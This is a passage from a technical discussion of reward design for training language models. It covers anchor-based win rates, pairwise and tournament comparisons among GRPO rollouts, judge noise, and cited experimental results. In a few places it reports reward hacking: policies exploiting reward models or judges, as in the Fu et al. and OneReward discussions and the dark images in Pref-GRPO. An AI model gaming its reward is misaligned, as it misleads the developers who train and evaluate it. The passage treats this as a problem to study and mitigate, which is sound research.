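which approaches zero when a rollout beats or loses to nearly every anchor. With the four anchors above, an improvement in quality from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the expected reward by 0.19, while one from 4 to 5 raises it by 0.03.

The curve is almost straight near the middle of the anchors, so the error is negligible for a group there, as the advantages for the four stories showed. The error matters when quality varies widely within a group. Three responses with qualities 0, 3 and 6 would have expected rewards of 0.40, 0.89 and 0.99. The middle response would have an advantage of zero if quality were the reward, but the win rate gives it +0.49, more than half of the best response's +0.90.

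The noise variance is the slope divided by n, so noise also shrinks where the curve flattens. But its standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the slope, while the difference in win rate between two similar responses shrinks in proportion to the slope itself, so real differences become harder to detect.

Developers could undo the flattening with a formula. For a single reference of quality a, the Bradley–Terry model gives

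q − a = log(p / (1 − p))

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) uses this relationship to show that average reward corresponds to the log-odds of winning plus a constant, not to the win rate itself. It adds that real preferences need not follow the model. When there are few comparisons, a rollout can also win all of them, which would make its estimated quality infinite.

Flattening can also be useful because very high scores from a reward model often reflect its errors. For this reason, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) chose a reward that levels off in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They sample ten responses from the initial model, then use a classic reward model to score these and the policy's response. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each difference in score into a probability that the policy's response wins, and the reward is the average of the ten probabilities.

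They trained a 2-billion-parameter model using PPO, the algorithm with a critic. When the model optimised the raw score, its responses beat the starting model's only 0.1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for length. When it optimised the averaged probabilities instead, its responses won 70.8% of the time. The reward model's predicted win rates matched those from a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8. The curve therefore flattened where the scores had already become unreliable.

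The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B's final win rate was about 62% with the averaged probabilities and 52% with the raw score, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the raw score, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

One reference worked as well as ten in their PPO experiments. This doesn't contradict RRC's finding that more references help, because a classic reward model calculates the probability of winning directly and has no random verdicts to average out. When a judge returns only wins and losses, each extra comparison reduces the noise.

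### A target that stays fixed but can saturate

RRC also argues that anchors should come from a fixed reference policy. If they come from the current policy, each update improves both the rollouts and the responses they have to beat, so the same response earns a lower reward later in training. With fixed anchors and a fixed judge, a response's expected reward stays the same throughout training. Wang and colleagues prove this by showing that the gradient term for changes in the reward function is zero.

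The proof is sound, but the practical benefit may be small under GRPO. Stronger anchors lower the rewards of all rollouts in a group, and subtracting the group mean removes most of that shift. A reward based on wins against other rollouts in the group depends entirely on the current policy, yet in RRC it performed about as well as a reward based on anchors. With the smaller judge, it scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 36.4% against 35.8%.

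A fixed target also stops being useful once the policy far surpasses it. If the four stories each improved by 4, A would beat all four anchors in 92% of passes, and D would do so in 78%. The expected gap between their rewards would fall from 0.21 to 0.04. They would differ in quality as much as before, but the reward would seldom reflect it. Developers would then need stronger anchors, so the target would no longer be fixed.

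### Anchors against all pairs

A common argument for anchors is that they save judge calls. With m rollouts and n anchors, the judge makes mn comparisons, while comparing every pair of rollouts in the group takes m(m − 1)/2.

| Rollouts in the group | One reference | Four anchors | Eight anchors | All pairs within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 120 |
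| 64 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 2,016 |

Comparing m responses with n anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs of responses only when n is less than (m − 1)/2, which means at most three anchors for a group of eight. Wang and colleagues call this "a typical setting in practice", but their main experiment used eight rollouts and eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons instead of 28. They also say that the number of comparisons for all pairs grows in proportion to m log m, although their own formula grows with the square of m. A sorting procedure could reach m log m by skipping some of the pairs.

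Comparing all pairs of rollouts is efficient in small groups because each verdict counts towards the rewards of two rollouts, while a verdict against an anchor counts towards only one. In a group of eight, comparing all pairs takes 28 comparisons and gives each rollout seven verdicts. Using eight anchors takes 64 comparisons and gives each rollout only one more verdict. In large groups, anchors require fewer comparisons because each extra rollout adds one comparison per anchor, rather than one for every rollout already in the group.

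Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons in either case. Aggarwal and colleagues do this in their all-pairs reward, which takes 56 comparisons for eight rollouts. Comparing eight rollouts with eight anchors in both orders would take 128. *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks, also scores each pair in both orders.

The number of judge calls doesn't always predict training time. RRC took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 hours with all pairs, even though the anchors needed more than twice as many comparisons. Wang and colleagues don't fully explain this, but one reason may be that the judge can compare a finished rollout with stored anchors immediately, while comparisons within a group have to wait for the other rollouts. Using eight votes per comparison added only 1.2 hours to the anchor run, so judging evidently wasn't the main bottleneck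 on their hardware. Anchors could be slower than all pairs with a larger judge, or more expensive with one that charges by the call.

The judge can also read several anchors in one call. *RankBuffer* (2026) stores a list of anchors for each prompt, ordered from worst to best, and has the judge place each rollout in that list. The position equals the number of anchors the rollout beats, so one call replaces n comparisons. But each call is longer, and a single mistake can move the rollout past several anchors.

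### Other training runs

Few other published training runs reward a response by the share of several fixed references it beats. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It stored responses from three opponent models and trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy to beat them. But it used only one opponent per prompt, usually one whose estimated strength was near the policy's, and gave each rollout 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. All rollouts for a prompt were compared with the same response, so the comparison was fair within the group. The opponent varied between prompts, but the reward was never averaged over several opponents, so it had only two levels.

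After 500 steps, this policy won 51.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, or 38.0% after adjusting for length. A policy trained on scores from a classic reward model reached 49.0% and 37.4%. The two rewards came from different models, so the comparisons alone may not explain the small difference. Zhao and colleagues did not test an average over all three opponents.

*RankBuffer* provides some of the evidence on rubrics that RRC lacks. It trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts with groups of eight rollouts, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and three to five weighted criteria per prompt. In the baseline, the judge scored each rollout under the rubric. In the main method, the judge used the same criteria to place rollouts among the anchors, then ranked any that fell between the same two anchors. A simpler version skipped that ranking, so those rollouts tied. This version is the closest of the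 three to an anchor win rate, although it converts positions into ranks and adds new anchors during training.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 72.7 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 65.4 |
| Position among anchors | 78.3 | 27.6 | 45.6 | 65.9 |
| Position among anchors, then ranking of ties | 82.8 | 30.2 | 48.8 | 67.3 |

Placement among anchors was clearly better than the rubric score only on AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, the two were within about a point, with the rubric score ahead on WildBench. Ranking the tied rollouts improved all four results, so most of the advantage outside AlpacaEval 2 came from comparing the policy's own responses with each other.

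The judge used the anchors' text. When it saw only their labels in order, the full method's AlpacaEval 2 result fell from 82.8% to 51.9%. But the same judge graded all four benchmarks, so the results may overstate how much improvement an independent reader would notice.

*RankBuffer* also reran both of RRC's win-count rewards. Counting wins within the group did best among the existing ranking methods, ahead of counting wins over anchors. The paper's new method came close to the within-group result with less than half the judge tokens. Its simpler version used 31,000 judge calls for the whole run, about one per rollout. Comparing all pairs for the same 32,000 rollouts would take 112,000 calls, and comparing each rollout with eight anchors separately would take 256,000.

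## Which reference responses should make up the set, and when do they stop being useful?

The anchors in the running example conveniently ranged in quality from just below the stories to well above them. Real anchors have no quality labels, and a badly chosen one wastes judge calls.

### How close an anchor has to be

Against a single anchor, a rollout's Bradley–Terry chance of winning, p, rises with its quality q at a slope of

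dp/dq = p(1 − p)

The slope is steepest, at 0.25, when the two are equally good. Now take two rollouts whose qualities differ by a small amount δ. Their chances of beating the anchor differ by about p(1 − p) × δ, while the difference between their verdicts has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second gives

δ × √(p(1 − p)/2)

Averaging V independent verdicts per rollout multiplies this ratio by √V, so the number of verdicts needed to tell the rollouts apart is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)).

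| Difference in quality between rollout and anchor | Better one wins | Slope | Verdicts needed, relative to an equal anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 14 |

A rough match is enough. An anchor that is off by 1 requires about a quarter more verdicts, but the number rises quickly beyond that.

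### One level or several

The next table compares three sets of four anchors. Each entry is the expected gap between the rewards of stories A and D, divided by the noise in that gap. The rows show the effect of improving all four stories by the same amount while the anchors stay fixed.

| Improvement of the stories | Four anchors at 0.4 | Anchors at −1, 0, 1 and 2 | Anchors at 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 |
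|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

The clustered set is best at the start, when the widest set would need about twice as many judge calls to do as well. After an improvement of 4, the clustered set would need more than six times as many calls as the widest one. Spreading the anchors upwards is therefore worthwhile if developers expect a lot of progress and don't plan to replace the set.

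### Evidence from ranking whole models

The largest test of anchor choice concerns benchmarks that rank chatbots by comparing each one's responses with those of a single model, the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the ranking depends on which model is the anchor. It used 22 models' responses to the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, a third of which are creative-writing requests. Five open-weight judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each possible anchor, the researchers then ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor and checked the result against the ranking from all pairs.

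They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, with a τ of 0.957 (5 of the 231 pairs reversed). The worst was o3, the strongest model, with a τ of 0.818 (21 pairs reversed). o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so a plain win or loss against it couldn't separate the others on those prompts.

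Agreement is highest when the anchor is a mid-ranked model and falls when it is among the strongest or weakest. The evidence is firmer for strong anchors. All five judges gave their least reliable ranking with o3 as the anchor, but Llama 4 Maverick, the study's example of a weak anchor, did worse than average with three judges and better with two. In a repeat on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the worst anchor was a weak early open model, Falcon 40B, which scored 0.600, compared with 0.964 for the best anchor.

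Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain the pattern by informativeness, the share of prompts on which two models get different verdicts against the anchor. It ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini, and it accounted for 59% of the variation in agreement between anchors. If one model is better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, detecting this reliably takes 617 such prompts. That requires a benchmark of 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini as the anchor, or 1,372 with o3. One weakness of the measure is that it also counts differences caused by judge noise as informative.

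The choice of anchor has a large effect on agreement with human rankings, which differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchor, depending on the judge. Between the best and worst judge, using all pairs, it differed by 0.18. This comparison exaggerates the anchor effect, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will usually lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges. The standard deviation was 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors and about 0.07 across judges, which still supports the conclusion that the two choices matter about equally.

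These results concern whole models, and the study trained nothing, so any lesson for rewards is an inference. A benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts per model, while GRPO has to rank a few rollouts on one prompt. But the mechanism is the one derived above, and it also appeared in QUEST's training, when its reports kept losing to a teacher's.

The researchers could estimate how informative each anchor was using just ten prompts and at least three models. The estimates were good enough to identify the worst anchors and had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results. This should carry over to training, so developers could test candidate anchors on a small sample of rollouts before they start.

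### Weak, medium and strong anchors together

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, deliberately used anchors of different strengths. They wanted to estimate how a model's accuracy varies with factors such as question difficulty when only 50 to 200 of 500 answers had correctness labels. To make up for the missing labels, they collected six auxiliary signals for every answer. Three were comparisons with a weak anchor (Ministral 3B), a medium one (Claude Haiku 3) and a strong one (Claude Opus 4.6). The others were a judge's average score, the variation in its scores across prompts, and the model's stated confidence.

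With all six signals, the squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than with the labels alone. Removing the three anchors left only 42% of the method's efficiency with 50 labels, 47% with 100 and 52% with 200, while removing any other kind of signal left 74% to 89%.

The contribution of each anchor is less clear. The researchers also removed the signals one at a time, but their summary gives only the median loss across all six, which was 17%. Another test suggests that the strong anchor may not have been crucial. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced Opus as the judge, the median gain fell to about 4. When it replaced Opus as both judge and strong anchor, the average gain was 3.8, which is only slightly lower, though a median and an average aren't strictly comparable.

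The questions had right answers, and the judge only had to pick the solution more likely to be correct. Two of the anchors were also among the three models being evaluated, so for those two, one of the three comparisons was against the same model. The study supports comparing against several anchors, but it doesn't show that anchors of graded strength work better than three of equal strength.

### Where to get the anchors

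Developers can take reference responses from the starting policy, a stronger model, human writers or a mixture of these. The table gives reasonable expectations for each option, but no study has compared them all side by side.

| Source | Quality compared with early rollouts | Diversity | Likely pull on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | About equal | Low, since samples share habits of plot and phrasing | Little beyond the judge's own taste |
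| Stronger model | Much better, so rollouts mostly lose | Low with one model, higher with several | Towards that model's length, structure and tone |
| Human writers | Very uneven | High | Towards the conventions of the community that wrote the texts |
| Mixture | Several levels | High | Depends on the proportions |

Responses sampled from the starting policy are the safest default because they match the first rollouts without any measurement. But they can be redundant, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is why very large anchor sets stopped helping. Adding a few responses from stronger models would extend the range of quality upwards. Human responses add variety, but they exist for only some prompts, and a judge that favours writing like its own may underrate a good human story.

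The anchors can pull the policy toward their style only through the judge, because the policy is never shown them. Under the Bradley–Terry model there is no pull, since a better rollout is more likely to beat every anchor. A pull arises if the judge treats the anchor as a model answer, as Shi and colleagues' judge did when they told it to discourage content that went beyond the reference. It can also arise if the judge's criteria change with the pair of responses it is comparing.

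### When anchors go stale

As the policy improves, it beats its old anchors more often. At a win rate of 90%, separating two similar rollouts takes 2.8 times as many verdicts as at 50%. At 95% it takes 5.3 times as many, and at 99% about 25 times.

Many training runs may never get that far. Fu and colleagues' policy eventually won 70.8% of comparisons with its starting model, which would require only about a fifth more verdicts if the rate were the same on every prompt. But the rate will vary between prompts. A 90% average might mean the policy wins nine times in ten on every prompt, or that it always wins on nine prompts and always loses on the tenth. In the second case, verdicts never differ within a group, so the reward provides no signal. It therefore helps to track how often verdicts differ within a group as well as the average win rate.

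Suppose the four stories have improved by 4 and the original anchors have qualities −1, 0, 1 and 2. Developers could keep the original anchors, add four harder ones with qualities 3, 4, 5 and 6, or use only the harder ones.

| Anchors | Calls per story | Expected reward, A | Expected reward, D | Gap divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old four | 4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Add four harder ones | 8 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
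| Replace the old four | 4 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Adding harder anchors while keeping the original four doubles the number of comparisons, and the original anchors contribute almost nothing to the reward signal. Keeping them does let developers compare the current win rate against those four with earlier values, but an occasional sample of rollouts would serve the same purpose with fewer comparisons.

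Replacing anchors on a schedule keeps the number of comparisons per response constant, but the reward scale changes abruptly each time. In the example, story A gets 0.58 after the replacement, the same reward it got before it improved. So the average reward can stay flat while the policy gets much better. The judge can compare some of the old anchors with the new ones to connect the two scales.

Developers could also choose anchors by current win rate, for instance keeping those that the policy beats 25% to 75% of the time. This adapts the set to each prompt, but it holds the average reward near one half, so that average is a poor measure of progress. The win rates are also hard to estimate. Eight rollouts with one verdict each give a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and each prompt may come up only a few times in training. *Elo-Evolve* avoided this problem by tracking the strength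 of whole opponent models instead of individual responses.

### Training runs that refresh their references

No published run seems to have compared fixed and refreshed text anchors with everything else equal. *RankBuffer* adds anchors during training, but it also differs from RRC's fixed-anchor method in other ways.

The closest case is *OneReward* (2025), in which Gong, Wang and colleagues trained an image-editing model to produce images that a judge prefers to those of a reference model. The reference model is either the frozen starting model or a moving average of the policy, which improves during training. Gong and colleagues warn that a weak reference makes the comparisons too easy and encourages the policy to exploit the judge.

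Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, freeze the previous version of a model as an anchor and replace it in every round of training. Their system beat one without an anchor by 2.5% on mathematics and 2.8% on general reasoning, but it rewards agreement with the majority answer, so no judge compares responses. They caution that a refreshed anchor isn't always informative and that a fixed one doesn't necessarily become useless. *ADPO* (2025) compared fixed and moving anchors, and the moving anchor did better in three of four noisy settings, by 5% to 11%. However, "anchor" there means the copy of the policy that limits each update, and the networks were tiny.

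### When the ranking depends on the set

In the cases so far, changing the anchors has changed how clearly the reward separates two rollouts, but not which one it favours on average. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, changing the anchors can also change which rollout the reward favours. Suppose a judge compares each of two stories, one tightly plotted and one lyrical, with two anchors, X and Y.

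| Rollout | Chance of beating X | Chance of beating Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plotted story | 70% | 40% |
| Lyrical story | 40% | 70% |

The judge usually prefers the plotted story to reference X but prefers reference Y to the plotted story, and its usual preferences for the lyrical story are the reverse. The plotted story therefore gets the higher reward when X is the only anchor, and the lyrical story does when Y is. With one anchor of each kind, the stories tie at 0.55. With two anchors like X and one like Y, the plotted story leads by 0.60 to 0.50. The ranking of the two stories thus depends on the mix of anchors in the set.

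Real judges show some of this. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) ranked models using each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout. Cycles can't account for all of these changes, because noise alone would make closely matched models swap places. Cycles between whole models were rare with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, probably because averaging over many prompts hides them. But inconsistent preferences became more common as the models got closer in quality. That is a bad sign for training, because rollouts from one policy tend to be close in quality and each reward covers only one prompt.

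An anchor win rate also hides cycles in the judge's preferences, because counting wins over anchors always produces a consistent-looking order. Wang and colleagues repair cycles by looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, but only when the judge compares rollouts directly with each other. A varied set of anchors makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but developers still have to decide which kinds of writing to include and in what proportions. Replacing the set may also reverse the order of two rollouts, and GRPO can't correct for that.

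## Why not compare the model's own responses with each other?

Developers have to collect anchors in advance, match them to the policy's level and eventually replace them. Comparing rollouts within a group avoids this work, because the policy has already written them, they are usually close in quality, and they improve as the policy does. A judge can compare them in several ways, which differ mainly in how many others each rollout is compared with.

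### From one opponent to all of them

The design that needs the least compute picks one rollout at random as the reference for the rest of the group. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). A rollout gets +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise. BRPO uses this number as the advantage, without subtracting the mean or dividing by the standard deviation.

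Wins and losses roughly cancel out when averaged over all possible references, but they may not in a single group. If the random reference is the best rollout, the update discourages all the others, including the second best. BRPO therefore drops a group when the absolute value of the sum of its rewards is more than 0.6 times the group size. With 16 rollouts, it keeps only groups with four to twelve wins. If the judge ranked all 16 without error, seven of the 16 possible references would fail this test, so 44% of groups would be dropped.

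Aggarwal and colleagues also pick a random rollout, the pivot, but keep more information from the judge. The judge compares the pivot with every other rollout, in both orders, and scores both responses from 0 to 10. Each rollout's reward, including the pivot's, is its average score over all the comparisons it appears in.

A tournament gives the stronger rollouts more opponents. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues shuffle eight rollouts into four pairs. Each winner receives a point and advances, until one rollout is left. The final points are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The draw matters, since the two best rollouts meet in the first round one time in seven, and one of them then leaves with nothing. The researchers therefore repeat the tournament with new draws, add up each rollout's points s, and rescale them:

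r = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

In the most expensive design, every rollout meets every other. With G rollouts, the reward is

r = wins / (G − 1)

| Design | Comparisons for eight rollouts | Judge calls with both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One random member as reference | 7 | 14 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 14 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 42 |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 |

The table shows the benefit of the extra comparisons for the four stories from the earlier examples. It gives the chance that the best story, A, gets a higher reward than the worst, D, under the Bradley–Terry model.

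| Method | Comparisons for four stories | A higher | Equal | D higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random member as reference | 3 | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Anchors of quality −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 16 | 61% | 25% | 13% |
| All pairs | 6 | 68% | 19% | 13% |

Comparing all pairs of responses ranks the two stories correctly more often than comparing each response with the four anchors, and it takes fewer than half as many comparisons. Each verdict counts towards two rewards, the paired responses are similar in quality, and A and D are also compared directly.

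A judge can also read the whole group at once. *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reason about emotions in videos, and had the judge compare four responses in one call before scoring each from 1 to 10. This needs the fewest calls, but the prompt gets longer as the group grows, and a mistake in that one call affects every reward.

### Writing with one random opponent

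Jia and colleagues used BRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter base model on Chinese writing tasks. Their judge wrote principles and a critique before scoring two responses. For comparison, they trained the same base model with GRPO and a classic reward model.

On pairs of existing cultural and creative writing, the classic reward model agreed with the recorded preference 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the comparing judge. But training with the comparing judge produced the better policy, which scored 3.84 on the team's own writing test, against 2.83 with the classic reward model and 1.23 before training. The policy trained with the classic reward model scored higher on the public WritingBench, at 8.87 against 8.29, but Jia and colleagues discount that score because many of that policy's responses had become unreadable.

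The gap was smaller when both methods started from a model that had already learned from examples, with scores of 3.93 and 3.69 on the team's test. Human raters compared these two policies on 166 prompts. They preferred the BRPO policy on 28 and the other policy on 18, and the remaining 120 were ties. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment also changed the judge and the training algorithm together, so it can't show how much of the gap came from using a group member as the reference.

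Jia and colleagues first considered using the best response from an earlier group as the reference, but rejected this because the policy would soon surpass it. RRC, by contrast, argued for fixed anchors so that the target would not change.

### One small judge, four rewards

Aggarwal and colleagues published the cleanest comparison of these designs in March 2026. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 chat prompts, with rollouts in groups of eight and an untrained copy of the same model as the judge. Only the reward method changed between runs, with the judge scoring each rollout alone, against a random pivot, in all pairs, or in all groups of three. The last two columns give win rates on Arena-Hard v2, each with its interval.

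| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.5 | 6.4 (5.8–7.1) | 6.9 (5.9–8.0) |
| Each rollout alone | 40.1 | 5.3 (4.6–6.1) | 12.4 (10.8–13.8) |
| Random pivot | 41.0 | 6.3 (5.5–7.1) | 13.9 (12.6–15.1) |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 (7.7–9.3) | 14.7 (13.3–16.5) |
| All groups of three | 42.0 | 10.1 (9.2–11.1) | 13.1 (11.7–14.9) |

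For creative writing, all four rewards, including plain scoring, roughly doubled the untrained model's win rate. Their intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish which is best. The results on hard prompts are clearer, since comparing all pairs and comparing groups of three both improved on the untrained model, while scoring alone and the pivot did not. But the intervals there probably reflect the choice of test prompts and not the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

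The methods also used very different numbers of judge calls. For each prompt, scoring all eight rollouts once takes eight calls and the pivot method takes 14. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 56, as does judging every group of three once. With 56 calls, the judge could instead score each rollout seven times, and averaging those scores would remove some noise and break many ties. Without that experiment, it's unclear how much of the gain on hard prompts came from comparing responses and how much came from using more judge calls.

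Another option is to use a better scorer. In the same setting, a policy trained with Athene, a classic reward model with 8 billion parameters, had a win rate of 15.8% on creative writing, higher than any of the four, but only 4.3% on hard prompts. A policy trained with Skywork, a classic reward model of the same size, had a win rate of 8.4% on creative writing. The choice of judge made more difference there than the choice between scoring and comparing.

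### Tournaments against rubrics and all pairs

Yang and colleagues added rubrics to the comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, using groups of eight responses and a 72-billion-parameter judge with the same prompt-specific rubric throughout. In the baselines, the judge gave one overall score from 0 to 10, scored each criterion separately, or compared every pair of responses. Another baseline, GDPO, also scored each criterion but normalised each criterion's rewards separately before combining them. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench. For the last column, a judge not used in training regraded the baseline policies from the first epoch.

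| Reward | First epoch | Second epoch | First epoch, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rubric score | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
| Score per criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| Score per criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| One knockout tournament | 42.4 | 50.2 | – |
| Two knockout tournaments | 51.0 | 53.0 | – |
| Three knockout tournaments | 52.3 | 47.8 | – |
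| Four knockout tournaments | 46.3 | 55.0 | – |

The comparisons clearly beat the two ordinary rubric rewards. The evidence that they beat GDPO is weaker, because GDPO had caught up with all-pairs comparison by the second epoch. How developers combine the criteria can therefore matter as much as whether the judge compares responses.

Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, including some in which the judge read four reports at once and chose two winners. They emphasise the best one, which beat all pairs by 6.0 points after the first epoch. The ten settings averaged 47.1 after the first epoch and 51.8 after the second, both only about a point above all pairs. Each result comes from a single training run, and the scores rise and fall erratically as the number of tournaments increases, which suggests that chance alone can move them by several points. The new judge's grades are better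 evidence for tournaments. It also graded four policies trained with the four-report version, and they scored 38.6 to 43.1, all higher than the 35.5 for all pairs.

A knockout tournament also distributes reward differently. If a judge ranks eight rollouts without error, comparing all pairs gives the best one an advantage of +1.53. A single tournament gives it +2.02 and gives all four first-round losers −0.83. The tournament therefore pushes the policy harder towards its best response but discards the order among those four. The choice between the two methods made little difference on HealthBench-Professional, a medical test, where tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5 and all pairs scored 51.7. The best rubric reward scored 50.6.

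Training on comparisons between rollouts takes longer than the number of calls suggests. A tournament takes seven calls per prompt, while giving each rollout an overall score takes eight. Yet training with the tournament took 60 hours, compared with an average of 11 for the scoring methods, and comparing all pairs took 89 hours. Each comparison call contains two long reports and can't start until both are finished.

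*ArenaRL* tries to improve the draw. The judge first compares every rollout with the policy's most likely response, then uses the results to seed a knockout, so that the strongest rollouts don't meet early. This takes 14 comparisons for a group of eight. The final ranking, counted from 0 for the best, sets the reward:

r = 1 − rank / (G − 1)

On travel planning, the policy trained with seeded knockouts won 32.5% of comparisons with a stronger model's plans, and the policy trained by comparing all pairs won 32.9%. Comparing rollouts only with the most likely response produced a policy that won 27.8%. With 250 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly three points, so seeded knockouts could still be somewhat worse than all pairs.

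*ArenaRL* also reports a large advantage over GRPO with a scoring judge. Across three writing benchmarks, its policy averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 before reinforcement learning. However, the judge that compared responses read the policy's reasoning as well as its answer, while the scoring judge read only the answer. Some of the advantage may come from that extra information.

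### Is it the comparing or the ranking that helps?

Developers can compute a win rate within the group by having the judge score each rollout separately, then counting how many others each one outscores. This adds no information about quality, but it limits the effect of extreme scores. With raw scores, if one rollout in a group of eight has an inflated score and the other seven are equal, the outlier gets an advantage of +2.65. With a win rate, if all eight scores differ, the top rollout gets +1.53, however far ahead it is.

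*Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested this on image generators. Training on win rates computed from scores consistently beat training on the scores themselves and greatly reduced a tendency to produce dark images that the reward model overrated. Training with a judge that compared images directly worked better still. So at least for images, part of the benefit researchers attribute to comparison comes from replacing scores with ranks.

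### A policy that judges itself

All-pairs training needs no outside model if the policy is also the judge. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng et al., 2026) had Qwen3-8B write four responses to each prompt and compare each pair four times, twice in each order, making 24 judgments per prompt. It rewarded responses for winning and judgments for agreeing with the overall ranking.

After a few dozen steps, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. On story writing, it beat the original model 61.5% of the time. Without the reward for consistent judgments, the AlpacaEval win rate was 54.5%. It was 54.0% without swapping the order of the responses, because the judge came to favour the second one.

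There is less evidence for comparing all pairs specifically. Ou and colleagues also used the model's own judgments to train it with Online-DPO, which learns directly from preferred and rejected responses. On stories, the all-pairs policy won only 50.5% of comparisons with the Online-DPO policy. They didn't train a policy with GRPO on rubric scores.

They also had to limit length, so they counted a win only if the two responses differed in length by less than about 20%, and they gave shorter winners more credit. This rule kept summaries near 600 tokens, whereas they quickly grew past 1,000 without it.

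### An average that can't rise

When rollouts are compared only with each other, the average reward can't show progress. Each comparison hands out exactly one point, or half a point to each side in a tie. With G rollouts there are G(G − 1)/2 points to share, and each rollout has G − 1 opponents, so the average win rate is always

(G(G − 1)/2) / (G(G − 1)) = 1/2

When a model's responses are compared with each other, their average win rate stays at one half whether the policy improves or gets worse. Yang and colleagues make the same point about tournament rewards, which can't show whether training has converged, so they relied on a separate benchmark. Developers could instead compare a few rollouts with fixed reference responses from time to time.

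The reward also doesn't show when all the responses are equally good or equally bad. With rubric scores, eight stories that all fail get the same score and cause no update. If a judge instead compares every pair and must pick a winner each time, the eight stories can't all tie, because each would need 3.5 wins. Even eight identical stories would get different rewards, and GRPO would turn those differences into full-sized advantages.

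The problem is noise, not the low absolute quality, which GRPO ignores under any reward. Learning from the best of eight poor stories is useful if it really is better than the others. If the latent qualities of eight rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.4, about the same as for the four stories, roughly a quarter of the variance in their win rates reflects real differences, but this falls to only about 2% if the standard deviation is 0.1.

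*ArenaRL* criticises scoring judges because, as rollouts become more alike, their scores bunch together and GRPO magnifies the judge's noise. But ranking doesn't remove that problem. *ArenaRL* assigns the same set of rewards to every group of eight, so the advantages always run from +1.53 to −1.53, however similar the rollouts are. It would be safer to average repeated verdicts and skip the division by the standard deviation. The win rates of similar rollouts would then approach one half and the update would shrink, unless the averages were turned back into ranks.

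### When no response is best

There is also a theoretical argument for comparing a policy with itself. Suppose a judge prefers plotted stories to comic ones, comic ones to lyrical ones, and lyrical ones to plotted ones, each 70% of the time. No score can represent these preferences, because each style would need a higher score than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle. Fixed anchors don't solve this. If they are all plotted stories, lyrical stories earn the highest average reward and the policy ends up writing only those, even though the judge prefers comic stories to lyrical ones.

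When responses are compared within the group, the reward changes as the policy changes. If 60% of the policy's stories are plotted, 20% are lyrical and 20% are comic, the expected win rates are 0.58 for lyrical stories, 0.50 for plotted ones and 0.42 for comic ones. Lyrical stories then become more common, which raises the reward for comic ones. When each style makes up a third of the stories, all three have a win rate of one half.

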